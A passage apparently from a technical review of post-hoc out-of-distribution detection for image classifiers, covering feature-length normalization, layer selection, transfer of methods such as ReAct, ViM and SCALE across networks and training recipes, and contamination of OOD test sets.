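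A detector that uses the same spread for every class rates short feature vectors as too familiar. Suppose a single feature averages 2 in class A, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 10 in class B, with a standard deviation of 3. If both classes have the same number of images, the shared standard deviation is 2.15. An unfamiliar input at 0.5 is 3 standard deviations from class A's average by that class's spread, but only 0.7 by the shared spread. A familiar class B image at 14 is 1.3 standard deviations from its class average by class B's spread, but 1.9 by the shared spread. The detector therefore rates the unfamiliar input as more familiar than the class B image.

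In the SwinV2-B, short feature vectors got small distances, whether the image was ID or OOD. Lengthening the OOD vectors improved detection, and shortening them made it worse. *Mahalanobis++* therefore divides every feature vector by its length, both when estimating μ_c and Σ and when scoring a new input. This lowered the SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%.

Feature length also helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors accept blank images. Müller and Hein found that synthetic images with little variation often produce small activations and therefore short feature vectors. The Mahalanobis score failed 5 of 17 tests with artificial images on a ConvNeXtV2, 10 on a SwinV2 and 14 on a ViT pretrained with captions. With normalized vectors, it failed none of the tests on all three models.

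Guglielmo and Masana compared length normalization with Ranked Activation Shift as preprocessing steps for the Mahalanobis score, using average FPR95 on the OpenOOD sets.

| Network | ID set | Original features | Length set to 1 | Ranked Activation Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 69.5% | 46.2% | 41.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 79.5% | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 49.5% | 52.0% | 48.9% |
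| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 33.6% | 24.3% | 22.1% |
| SwinV2-S | ImageNet | 52.4% | 38.9% | 37.6% |

Normalizing the length helps in four of the five cases, but the ResNet-50 gets slightly worse. Müller and Hein report that normalization lowered the average FPR95 across 44 ImageNet networks from 42.5% to 34.9%. Only three networks got worse, including this ResNet-50. The other two were ViTs whose vector lengths already behaved roughly as a Gaussian predicts, so there was little to correct.

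A ResNet-101 improved by 2.4 points and a ResNet-152 by 6.1, so the ResNet design itself isn't the obstacle. Another ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive loss, went from 95.5% to 44.5%. Such a loss usually compares only the directions of vectors, so it does little to keep their lengths consistent.

Ranked Activation Shift also gives all vectors the same length, but it fixes the individual activation values too. On CIFAR-100, it reduced FPR95 by 29.5 points, compared with 6.6 for length normalization. Most of the damage on that dataset seems to come from how activation is distributed within the vector rather than from the vector's length.

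Feature length causes a related problem for normalizing flows, which are learned models of probability density. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) points out that a flow can assign a low likelihood to a perfect photograph of a cat because its feature vector is unusually long. Normalizing the features substantially improved detection on far-OOD sets. The flow's likelihood then correlated with the original length, even though the flow no longer received it. The direction of a feature vector evidently carries some of the same information as its length.

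### How well energy works without size

Ranked Activation Shift keeps only the order of the units, so it can also be used to test how much the energy score depends on feature size. Order alone is often enough to do better than the original values. The shifted vectors gave a higher AUROC than plain energy in all eight combinations of dataset and network that Guglielmo and Masana tested, with gains ranging from 0.24 points for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 25.5 points for a ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet.

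For some OOD sets, though, feature size was useful. The shift improved detection for 16 of the 22 pairs of ID and OOD sets in the four main OpenOOD setups, made no difference for one and worsened it for five. The two largest losses were on SVHN and MNIST, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. These two sets had the lowest average energy scores before the shift, 5.81 and 5.37, compared with 9.09 for CIFAR-10. Their weak activations were a good sign that the inputs were unfamiliar, and the shift raised both averages by about 1.

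Feature size also matters for some other scores. When Guglielmo and Masana applied the shift before ViM, AUROC improved slightly on three ID sets but fell from 84.29% to 82.47% for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet. SCALE, whose multiplier depends on activation sizes, also does better on this network than energy after the shift.

None of this isolates the effect of length, because the shift also removes unusual peaks and differences in how evenly activation is spread. Computing the energy score from vectors scaled to a common length would be a cleaner test. The order of the units also retains some information about size, because it records which activations were larger than others.

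### Reading a score from an earlier layer

Sun and colleagues also looked at earlier layers when they developed ReAct and found that the activation patterns of ID and OOD images were less distinctive there. Early layers mostly respond to edges and simple textures, which familiar and unfamiliar photographs share. A later study reached a more favourable conclusion. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the energy formula to the activations of each hidden layer l instead of the logits:

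$$S_l(x)=\log\sum_i e^{a_{l,i}(x)}$$

Large activations dominate this sum, so the score mainly measures how strongly the layer responds. It needs no class weights, but a higher value need not mean a more familiar input. In some layers that separated the images well, OOD inputs had the higher values under this formula, the reverse of what the logits showed.

Guglielmo and Masana used an oracle with access to the test images' OOD labels to choose the hidden layer with the best AUROC and whether high or low values count as familiar. Each cell below gives the AUROC of the energy score on the logits, followed by that of the best hidden layer. The ResNet is a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets.

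| ID set | OOD sets | ResNet | EfficientNet-B7 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 87.58% → 90.25% | 97.39% → 87.43% | 90.91% → 79.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 91.21% → 96.00% | 98.91% → 99.74% | 93.90% → 96.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.91% → 71.57% | 87.46% → 84.21% | 88.81% → 81.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 79.77% → 86.08% | 86.91% → 99.80% | 87.23% → 97.98% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 82.50% → 86.72% | 75.02% → 78.83% | 69.72% → 62.19% |
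| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.86% → 76.13% | 86.53% → 93.02% | 83.49% → 81.40% |
| ImageNet | near | 75.89% → 79.04% | 65.16% → 85.24% | 62.93% → 74.06% |
| ImageNet | far | 89.47% → 89.75% | 81.65% → 94.49% | 78.71% → 88.43% |

The best hidden layer beat the logits in 10 of the 12 far-OOD comparisons but in only 6 of the 12 near-OOD ones. The oracle selects only among hidden layers, so the layer it selects can still lose to the logits. Where it lost, no hidden layer separated the images as well as the logits did, at least with this score.

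The gains were most consistent for covariate shift. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a hidden layer detected all 19 kinds of corruption in CIFAR-10-C better than the logits, and average AUROC rose from 78.1% to 93.9%. Noise and contrast changes alter the low-level patterns that early layers respond to, while later layers may suppress these changes to recognize the object. However, flagging these images would be a mistake for a system meant to reject only new classes.

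### Choosing layers without OOD images

A deployed detector can't know in advance which layer will work best. Guglielmo and Masana tried to avoid choosing one by combining the energies of all layers into a single vector. They measured how unusual this vector was compared with those of training images, using a Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest neighbours or the reconstruction error of a small autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, all three did worse on average than the energy score on the logits. The nearest-neighbour version came closest, with an AUROC of 85.09% on near-OOD sets and 88.98% on far-OOD sets, compared with 87.58% and 91.21% for the energy score. The Mahalanobis version reached 99.05% on MNIST but only 63.73% on Places365.

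*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* alters ID images to create substitutes for OOD images. It measures the size of the response in each block of layers, selects the block with the largest ratio of response size between ID images and their altered versions, and uses the size of that block's response as the score. The method needs no real OOD data to select a block, but the selected block may not suit OOD images that differ from ID images in ways the substitutes don't.

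Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, choose a set of layers without any OOD images, real or artificial. Their method is designed for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog", so it doesn't need a classifier trained on the ID classes. The method works as follows:

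1. Pass the output of each candidate layer through CLIP's final projection, compare the result with the text for every ID class, and convert the similarities to probabilities. The highest probability is the layer's score.
2. Form combinations of layers that always include the last one, and average the scores within each combination.
3. Compute these averages for a sample of unlabelled ID images and sort them into the bins of a histogram.
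4. With p_b as the share of images in bin b, choose the combination with the lowest entropy:

$$H=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b$$

Meza De la Jara and colleagues take low entropy, which occurs when most ID images fall into a few bins, as a sign that the combination will separate ID from OOD images. Low entropy doesn't guarantee separation, because OOD scores may be concentrated in the same place. Suppose one layer gives every image a score of 0.001. Averaging that score with the last layer's score roughly halves all differences between images, so the scores occupy fewer bins of a fixed width, but the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. Because the criterion doesn't measure the gap between ID and OOD scores, it needs support from experiments.

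In experiments with CLIP, Meza De la Jara and colleagues report gains of up to 10% on far-OOD sets and more than 7% on near-OOD sets over earlier training-free methods. With ImageNet as the ID set and a ViT-B/16 as CLIP's image encoder, average FPR95 fell from 42.27% with the last layer alone to 30.70%, compared with 33.12% for the best competing method. FPR95 fell most on Textures, from 57.34% to 25.51%, but rose on SUN from 37.41% to 45.58%.

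### Why the layer studies disagree

Meza De la Jara and colleagues also tested single layers, and most of their networks did best at or near the last one. The two studies score layers differently, which may explain why this seems to contradict the oracle results. To score an early layer of a supervised ViT, Meza De la Jara and colleagues apply the classifier that the network learned for its final features. This classifier's class probabilities for early features are almost uniform, though those features may contain useful information in a form it cannot use. Guglielmo and Masana's energy formula avoids this mismatch because it works on the activations directly.

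In 2026 experiments with Ranked Activation Shift, Guglielmo and Masana shifted the activations of one ResNet-18 layer at a time, ran the rest of the network and computed the energy score from the logits. On CIFAR-10, shifting a BatchNorm layer late in the network was noticeably better than shifting the penultimate layer. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, no layer gave a large enough gain to be worthwhile. Information in an early layer still has to pass through all later layers, which may discard it, so the result doesn't rule out a useful score taken directly from the early layer. Shifting several layers at once helped in some cases, including both CIFAR datasets, but did worse on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt-T.

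The benefit of averaging layers also depends on pretraining. In CLIP, distant layers represent images quite differently but often assign the highest probability to the same class, so averaging them adds information without combining too many conflicting predictions. Averaging changed little for supervised ViTs, whose early layers assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes. Training with captions or a contrastive loss doesn't guarantee an improvement, however. SigLIP 2, also trained on images and text, improved less reliably, and a larger CLIP model got worse when the combination included too many layers.

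The type of shift explains much of the remaining difference between these findings. Hidden layers did best on corruptions and on OOD sets that look obviously different from the training data, whereas unfamiliar classes that look like the training classes often required the later layers. Sun and colleagues studied new classes, so the strong results on corrupted images don't contradict their finding about early layers.

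The largest gains also depend on using the test answers to choose the layer and the direction of the score. An oracle can use one layer for digits and another for textures, and can reverse the score's direction between them, but a real detector must fix its rule before it sees either. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that the best combinations were similar across OOD sets for the same ID set, but differed considerably between ID sets. The layers may therefore have to be chosen again for each new application.

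## How well the methods transfer across architectures and training recipes

A post-hoc method has to work on whatever network the user already has, but most results so far come from a few networks, often the same ResNet-50. Other networks can differ from it in architecture (the type and arrangement of layers) or in training recipe. Published networks usually differ in both, so when a method fails on one, it is hard to tell which difference is the cause.

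Early tests of transfer were limited. Sun and colleagues reported that ReAct also helps on MobileNet, a small convolutional network designed for phones. This was a fairly easy test because MobileNet, like a standard ResNet, uses BatchNorm and has non-negative features.

### ViM and ReAct on six networks

Besides BiT, Wang and colleagues tested two convolutional networks (RepVGG and ResNet-50d, a slightly modified ResNet-50) and three transformers (DeiT, Swin and ViT-B/16). Swin and ViT-B/16 were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger dataset with about 21,000 classes. The table gives the average AUROC over the same four OOD sets used for BiT.

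| Network | ID accuracy | MSP | Energy | ReAct | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 81.30% | 77.25% | 78.48% | 84.53% | 86.62% | 90.91% |
| RepVGG | 80.52% | 78.10% | 76.36% | 49.14% | 86.07% | 87.81% |
| ResNet-50d | 80.52% | 77.99% | 71.08% | 82.93% | 88.33% | 89.22% |
| DeiT | 81.98% | 79.48% | 72.80% | 77.37% | 85.03% | 85.25% |
| Swin | 85.27% | 87.57% | 87.77% | 90.17% | 92.16% | 94.11% |
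| ViT-B/16 | 85.43% | 89.40% | 94.90% | 95.11% | 96.02% | 96.23% |

ViM has the highest average AUROC on every network. It leads the next best method by more than four points on BiT, but by less than two on the other five networks, and by only about 0.2 on DeiT and the ViT. ViM also has the best FPR95 on five of the six networks, but on DeiT it ranks sixth of nine methods, with 69.95% against 66.43% for MSP.

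Energy does better than MSP on the original ResNet-50 but worse on RepVGG, ResNet-50d and DeiT, by up to 7 points. This can also affect methods that build on the energy score. On DeiT, ReAct improves on energy by almost 5 points but still does worse than MSP.

ReAct does no better than random scoring on RepVGG. Its AUROC is 49.14%, and its FPR95 of 98.96% is worse than the 95% expected from random scores. Wang and colleagues set the cap at the 99th percentile for all six networks because this had worked much better than the usual 90th on BiT and the ViT. They didn't tune it for RepVGG, which could have avoided the loss, since a high enough cap leaves every activation unchanged and gives the same result as the energy score. It is surprising that clipping about 1% of ID activations does so much damage. RepVGG's features are non-negative, so negative values can't be the reason. Perhaps its largest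 activations contain most of the evidence for the correct class.

Although the ViT does better than BiT on average, ViM's AUROC on Textures is lower with the ViT (95.34%) than with BiT (98.92%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the ViT responds strongly to small patches of an image. A texture can contain the same patches as an ImageNet object without showing the object. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

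ViM looks less reliable on the OpenOOD benchmark, where Guglielmo and Masana compared it with energy on four networks:

| ID set and network | AUROC, energy | AUROC, ViM | FPR95, energy | FPR95, ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 90.61% | 48.24% | 34.31% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.15% | 75.26% | 56.26% | 62.69% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.51% | 82.86% | 45.01% | 48.39% |
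| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 84.29% | 50.46% | 43.04% |

ViM was fitted with evaluation images because some of the training data was unavailable, which may have put it at a disadvantage. On CIFAR-10, ViM reached 91.88% when fitted with training images, 1.3 points more than in the table. A difference of that size would not make up for the losses of almost 5 points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

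The choice of OOD sets probably explains part of the contrast with the 2022 results. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, ViM beats energy on Textures by 97.97% to 88.70% but loses on SSB-Hard by 65.54% to 72.08%. The 2022 comparison didn't include SSB-Hard, so it didn't show how ViM handles classes that closely resemble the training classes.

### Shaping methods on newer architectures

Guglielmo and Masana also ran the shaping methods on four ImageNet networks whose features can be negative: EfficientNet-B0, two sizes of ConvNeXt and a ViT-B/16. The table gives average AUROC over the five OpenOOD sets. The AdaSCALE results are for the version that scales activations.

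| Method | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.03% | 76.76% | 69.36% | 59.36% | 72.35% |
| ReAct | 87.15% | 84.27% | 77.87% | 80.85% | 79.12% |
| DICE | 83.80% | 43.32% | 57.78% | 58.10% | 75.53% |
| ASH-P | 85.44% | 63.24% | 31.68% | 16.89% | 22.32% |
| ASH-B | 88.75% | 47.50% | 31.01% | 65.33% | 52.57% |
| ASH-S | 89.68% | 56.18% | 32.59% | 26.86% | 22.68% |
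| SCALE | 90.42% | 59.05% | 60.10% | 65.22% | 68.64% |
| AdaSCALE | 91.62% | 84.62% | 84.32% | 85.79% | 82.43% |
| Ranked Activation Shift | 86.55% | 83.78% | 83.31% | 84.86% | 81.48% |

ReAct beats the energy score on all five networks, by 3 points on the ResNet-50 and 21 on ConvNeXt-B. SCALE is more than 3 points better than ReAct on the ResNet-50 but does worse than the energy score on EfficientNet-B0, ConvNeXt-T and the ViT. The table shows each of the older shaping methods at its best setting, so a poorly chosen percentile doesn't explain these failures.

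An AUROC far below 50% means that the score usually rates OOD images as more in-distribution than ID images. ASH-S does this on the ViT in about 77% of ID-OOD pairs, so reversing its score would give an AUROC of 77.32%, better than energy. But a user without OOD examples couldn't know to reverse the score, and doing so on the ResNet-50 would reduce the AUROC to about 10%.

Guglielmo and Masana attribute the failures of ASH and SCALE to negative features, which distort the ratio r that sets the multiplier. On the ViT, however, most of the damage must come from pruning, which sets even strongly negative activations to zero. ASH-P, which prunes but has no multiplier, has almost the same AUROC as ASH-S, while SCALE, which has the multiplier but doesn't prune, scores less than 4 points below energy.

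The multiplier does more harm on EfficientNet-B0, where SCALE's AUROC is almost 18 points below energy's, but on ConvNeXt-B SCALE beats energy by 6 points. ConvNeXt-B is probably an exception, because Kim and colleagues found that SCALE lost an average of about 6 points on seven other networks with negative features.

The sign of a network's features doesn't fully predict whether a method will work. SCALE does almost 5 points worse than energy on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, even though that network's features are non-negative. AdaSCALE uses the same ratio as SCALE but does well on all four of the newer networks, including those with negative features, probably because it chooses the percentile separately for each input.

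The type of normalization explains less. EfficientNet-B0 uses BatchNorm, like the ResNet-50, while the ConvNeXts and the ViT use LayerNorm. ReAct helps in both groups, which supports the earlier finding that clipping doesn't depend on BatchNorm's stored statistics. SCALE fails on EfficientNet-B0 even though that network uses BatchNorm.

Ranked Activation Shift, which uses only the order of the activations, has fairly even results across networks. AdaSCALE has a higher AUROC on all five, by 5 points on the ResNet-50 and by about 1 point on each of the others. But Ranked Activation Shift has a lower FPR95 on the four newer networks (55.19% against 56.73% on the ViT, for example), and it doesn't need a second pass through the network.

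CORE outperforms energy on all five networks in its own evaluation, which suggests that it transfers well too. But no two of these networks differ only in training recipe, so the comparison can't show how much CORE depends on the recipe.

### The same architecture with different training

The energy score has an AUROC of 94.90% on Wang and colleagues' ViT-B/16 but only 72.35% on Guglielmo and Masana's. The two networks have the same architecture, but their accuracies of 85.43% and 81.14% show that they are different trained models. Both studies tested on iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, but Wang and colleagues also used ImageNet-O, while Guglielmo and Masana also used SSB-Hard and NINCO.

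DeiT allows a cleaner comparison, because it has essentially the same layers as the ViT-B/16 and Wang and colleagues tested both on the same images. The main difference is in how they were trained. DeiT learned from ImageNet alone, with a recipe designed for the smaller dataset. These are the AUROCs of the energy score:

| OOD set | ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | DeiT, ImageNet only | Difference |
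|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 97.11% | 74.50% | 22.6 points |
| Textures | 93.39% | 77.47% | 15.9 points |
| iNaturalist | 98.66% | 78.63% | 20.0 points |
| ImageNet-O | 90.46% | 60.60% | 29.9 points |

The average difference is 22 points, with no real change of architecture. ViM loses only half as much, falling from 96.23% to 85.25%.

Pretraining on more classes can give a network better features for telling objects apart. It can also make the test easier, because the network may already have learned the supposedly unfamiliar classes. The difference is largest on ImageNet-O, which comes from the larger ImageNet collection, so pretraining on ImageNet-21K probably included many of its classes. It is smallest on Textures, which shows surface patterns instead of objects. DeiT's training recipe also differs in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

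The original ResNet-50 can be compared in a similar way with ResNet-50d, which changes a few layers and comes with a newer training recipe that raises accuracy from 76.17% to 80.52%. Guglielmo and Masana tested the first network and Wang and colleagues tested the second, and both included iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O among their OOD sets. Averaged over these three sets, the energy score's AUROC falls from 89.5% to 76.8%, while ViM's falls only from 92.7% to 92.0%. The newer network's logits are evidently much less useful for detection, but its features still contain most of the information that ViM uses.

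A change in training can also help one detector and hurt another. Guglielmo and Masana used two versions of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and two versions of an ImageNet ResNet-50 in different experiments. They report results for the ordinary Mahalanobis score and a relative version, which compares the distance to the nearest class with the distance to the training data as a whole. The table gives average FPR95 on the OpenOOD sets.

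| Network | Version | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | OpenOOD | 38.1% | 29.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | timm | 69.5% | 52.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | original recipe | 71.9% | 50.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | TorchVision 2 recipe | 49.5% | 62.5% |

TorchVision and timm are software libraries that also distribute trained networks. On CIFAR-10, both scores perform much worse with the timm version. On ImageNet, the TorchVision 2 recipe improves the ordinary score by 22 points but worsens the relative score by 12. Which score performs better therefore depends on which ResNet-50 is tested.

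Results can vary even when the recipe stays the same. OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 come from three training runs with different random seeds. Averaged over the six OOD sets, the standard deviation of AUROC across runs was 0.37 points for ViM, 0.99 for energy, 1.63 for ReAct, 1.82 for SCALE and 3.91 for ASH-B. SCALE's FPR95 varied by 8.5 points. A difference of one or two points between shaping methods on a single CIFAR-10 network is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

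### Fifty-six versions of a ResNet-50

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) studied the effect of training more systematically in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes and applied 21 detectors to each. They excluded networks also trained on other images, so that no OOD class could be familiar from pretraining. They retuned the detectors' settings for each network on a validation set of ID and OOD images, since the defaults were mostly chosen for the original recipe.

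Their eight test sets fall into four categories: the near-OOD and far-OOD sets of OpenOOD v1.5, extreme (handwritten digits and pictures of clothing) and synthetic (artificial images such as those a faulty camera might produce). Some of the results are as follows, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and test sets:

| Training | ID accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.90% | 88.90% |
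| Strong adversarial training | 56.15% | 74.45% |
| Only images with altered textures | 60.22% | 84.65% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| RegMixup | 76.69% | 88.14% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% |
| SimCLRv2 (self-supervised) | 74.96% | 87.99% |
| SupCon (supervised contrastive) | 77.37% | 79.02% |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 84.65% |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 75.69% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% |

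In adversarial training, the network learns from images with small changes designed to fool it. The row for ordinary training reports results for a network from that series with the size of the changes set to zero.

All these networks use BatchNorm and have non-negative features, yet their average AUROC ranges from 74% to 90%. The training recipe alone can therefore make a large difference. The TorchVision 2 network has the highest accuracy of all 56 and the second-lowest AUROC. Accuracy can't explain the 9-point AUROC gap between timm A1 and A1h, whose accuracies differ by 0.01 points.

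Earlier studies often found that more accurate classifiers are also better at out-of-distribution detection. Krumpl and colleagues found this only up to the accuracy of the original training recipe, 76.19%. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 in that range, −0.08 above it, and 0.04 over all networks.

The positive part of this relationship may reflect adversarial training more than accuracy. Most of the less accurate networks belong to the adversarial series, where larger changes to the images reduce both accuracy and AUROC. The network trained only on images with altered textures is also inaccurate, at 60.22%, but its AUROC is 10 points higher than the strongly adversarial network's. The negative correlation above the baseline is too weak to predict much about individual networks. The drops for CutMix, SupCon and TorchVision 2 are much clearer evidence that some recipes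 harm detection.

### Why MixUp and CutMix might hurt

The effect of augmentation on AUROC depends on the method. AugMix combines several altered copies of the same image and keeps its label, and the resulting network has a slightly higher AUROC than the ordinary one. MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and also blends the labels. Networks trained with either of these have a lower AUROC than the ordinary one.

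The blended labels are a plausible cause because they limit how large the gap between logits should be. With an ordinary label, a larger lead for the correct class always lowers the loss. Suppose MixUp blends a dog and a car in the proportion 80:20. The loss is now lowest when the softmax gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which requires a gap of

$$z_{\text{dog}}-z_{\text{car}}=\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}=1.39$$

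between the two logits. A larger gap increases the loss. Label smoothing, another common technique, has a similar effect because it moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. If it spreads 10% evenly over 1,000 classes, the best gap is about 9.1. Training then has less reason to give very clear ID images especially high logits, which the energy score relies on to separate them from unfamiliar images.

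This fits Krumpl and colleagues' finding that MixUp, CutMix and the TorchVision 2 recipe compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so that ID and OOD images overlap more. RegMixup also supports the explanation. It keeps the ordinary loss on unblended images and adds a loss on blended ones, and its AUROC is almost the same as with ordinary training. However, the comparison includes only one network per recipe, so other differences in training may contribute.

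The networks' calibration errors support the same conclusion. Calibration error measures the average gap between a network's confidence and its actual accuracy. It is 41.27% for TorchVision 2 and 43.78% for timm A1h, the two networks with the lowest AUROC outside the adversarial series. TorchVision 2 is right 80.92% of the time, so even if it were always 100% confident, it would be overconfident by only 19.08 points on average. More than half of its calibration error must therefore come from too little confidence. Familiar images often get a low softmax probability too, so a low probability is a weak sign that an image is unfamiliar.

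A well-calibrated network can still be poor at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. The network trained with the timm D recipe has a calibration error of 2.97%, but its AUROC is 83.47%, more than 5 points lower than with ordinary training.

### Detecting mistakes instead of unfamiliar images

Higher accuracy could improve detection simply because the classifier misclassifies fewer ID images. A classifier is usually less confident about the ID images it misclassifies, so a detector that uses confidence scores tends to mistake them for OOD images.

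Krumpl and colleagues measured AUROC separately for correctly and incorrectly classified ID images. They highlight three detectors, including KNN and GRAM. KNN uses the distance from an image's feature vector to nearby training vectors. GRAM measures how channels vary together in several layers and compares the result with the patterns in training images.

| Detector | Correct ID images against OOD | Misclassified ID images against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID images |
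|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

MSP is good at detecting the classifier's mistakes, which makes it worse at separating misclassified images from OOD images. GRAM doesn't distinguish correctly classified images from misclassified ones at all, so the classifier's mistakes don't affect its OOD detection.

The figures also show how much MSP could gain from accuracy alone. Its overall AUROC is the average of the first two columns, weighted by the shares of correct and misclassified images. At an accuracy of 76%, this gives

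$$0.76\times 90.72\%+0.24\times 67.70\%=85.2\%$$

and at 81% it gives 86.3%. Five more points of accuracy would therefore raise MSP's AUROC by about one point if nothing else changed. The differences between recipes are often much larger, so changes in the scores themselves must matter more than the number of mistakes.

### Specialists and generalists

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to find the sources of the differences in AUROC. The category of OOD images accounts for 34.2% of the variance, the network for 9.7% and the detector for 7.1%. The interaction between network and detector accounts for another 21.1%, meaning that the best detector depends on the network. The two Mahalanobis scores on the two ResNet-50s are an example. The interaction's share rises to 33.4% without the near-OOD sets, on which all detectors perform poorly.

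SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21. Its failures on other architectures therefore don't make it a poor choice for a ResNet-50, at least if the user can tune its percentile for that network. But its results vary widely, and like ReAct and ASH, it does best on networks trained with the original recipe or a similar one. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that these methods are specialized for the activation patterns of the network they were developed on. Among the more accurate networks, SCALE and ReAct also lose more detection performance than most other detectors as accuracy rises.

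GRAM, with an average rank of 6.54, is more consistent. Its AUROC is on average only 1.74 points lower than on the original network. The average drop is 2.17 points for fDBD, which measures how far a feature vector is from the classifier's decision boundaries. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this stability to the methods' use of statistics and distances that depend less on the absolute size of activations.

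GRAM ranks well in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison, but Guglielmo and Masana list an average AUROC of 72.50% for it on the standard ResNet-50 in OpenOOD, far below the energy score's 84.03%. Krumpl and colleagues chose an implementation closer to the original method, and their averages include digits, clothing and artificial images. Either difference could partly explain why the two results disagree.

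For networks trained with the original recipe, Krumpl and colleagues recommend the methods that perform best on established benchmarks. For networks trained with strong regularization or other advanced techniques, they suggest either detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis score, or a separate evaluation on the specific network. The separate evaluation is safer, because the relative Mahalanobis score did worse with TorchVision 2, one of these advanced recipes. It accepted 62.5% of OOD images on the ResNet-50 trained with that recipe, compared with 50.6% on the original network.

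## How test images and tuning affect reported results

Evaluating a detector on one's own network helps only if the OOD test images contain no objects from the training classes. If some do, the detector's score drops when it correctly identifies those images as in-distribution.

### ImageNet objects in the OOD sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each common OOD set for ImageNet and ignored the few they couldn't judge. Some images came from categories that ImageNet already covers, such as "hayfield" in Places, which falls under ImageNet's "hay". Others happened to include an object from an ImageNet category, such as a plate next to a table knife.

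The contamination rate limits what a perfect detector could score. Such a detector would treat an image with an ImageNet object like any other ImageNet photograph. If these images make up a share q of the OOD set, it ranks every clean image correctly and does no better than chance on the rest, so

$$\text{AUROC}=1-\frac{q}{2},\qquad \text{FPR95}=0.95\,q$$

| OOD set | Images with ImageNet objects | AUROC of a perfect detector | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
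|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70% | 57% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% | 79% | 40% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87% | 24% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 90% | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 98% | 5% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 99% | 2% |

With samples of 400, the higher contamination rates could be off by about 5 points, but that doesn't explain the published results on Places. ReAct's AUROC there was 91.58%. Even if it ranked all the clean images correctly, it must have scored the contaminated images below ImageNet photographs in about 86% of comparisons. Much of its success on Places therefore comes from rejecting images that show a training class. The contamination criterion is strict, and rejecting a landscape with a small familiar object in the background is defensible, but rejecting a hayfield is not, because its main subject, hay, is a training class.

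SSB-Hard matters more for recent comparisons because it makes up half of OpenOOD's near-OOD average for ImageNet. If OpenOOD's version is as contaminated as the sample, a perfect detector would reach only 79% on it. The energy score on a ResNet-50 reaches 72.08%, so the low near-OOD results reflect the test set as well as the detectors.

Bitterwolf and colleagues scored a ViT with MSP and with the Mahalanobis distance, before and after removing the contaminated images. On Places, removing them lowered FPR by 19.6% for MSP and 26.3% for Mahalanobis. On Species, a collection of wildlife photographs with a contamination rate of 57%, FPR fell by 25.6% and 33.2%. Cleaning widened the gap between the two detectors but didn't reverse their order. Contamination can also distort comparisons between networks. In one photograph of an empty desert road, the ViT confidently recognized a pole, which is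 an ImageNet class, and the test counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and rejected the image, which the test counted as correct.

For NINCO, the same researchers chose 64 categories that no ImageNet class covers, 35 of them from Species, and looked at every image themselves. They displayed a ViT's top five predictions next to each image to remind themselves of the thousand ImageNet classes. They discarded an image if an ImageNet object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if it showed only an animal's tracks or remains.

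On the clean images, energy, ReAct and nearest-neighbour distance didn't consistently beat MSP across networks. The relative Mahalanobis score and a score based on cosine similarity to the class averages mostly beat it. The overall conclusions were similar on cleaned samples of eleven older sets.

NINCO also shows which classes a detector misses. The best combination on average was the Mahalanobis score on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but it still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network tends to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which the network confuses with bagels.

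### How a narrow test set can favour one method

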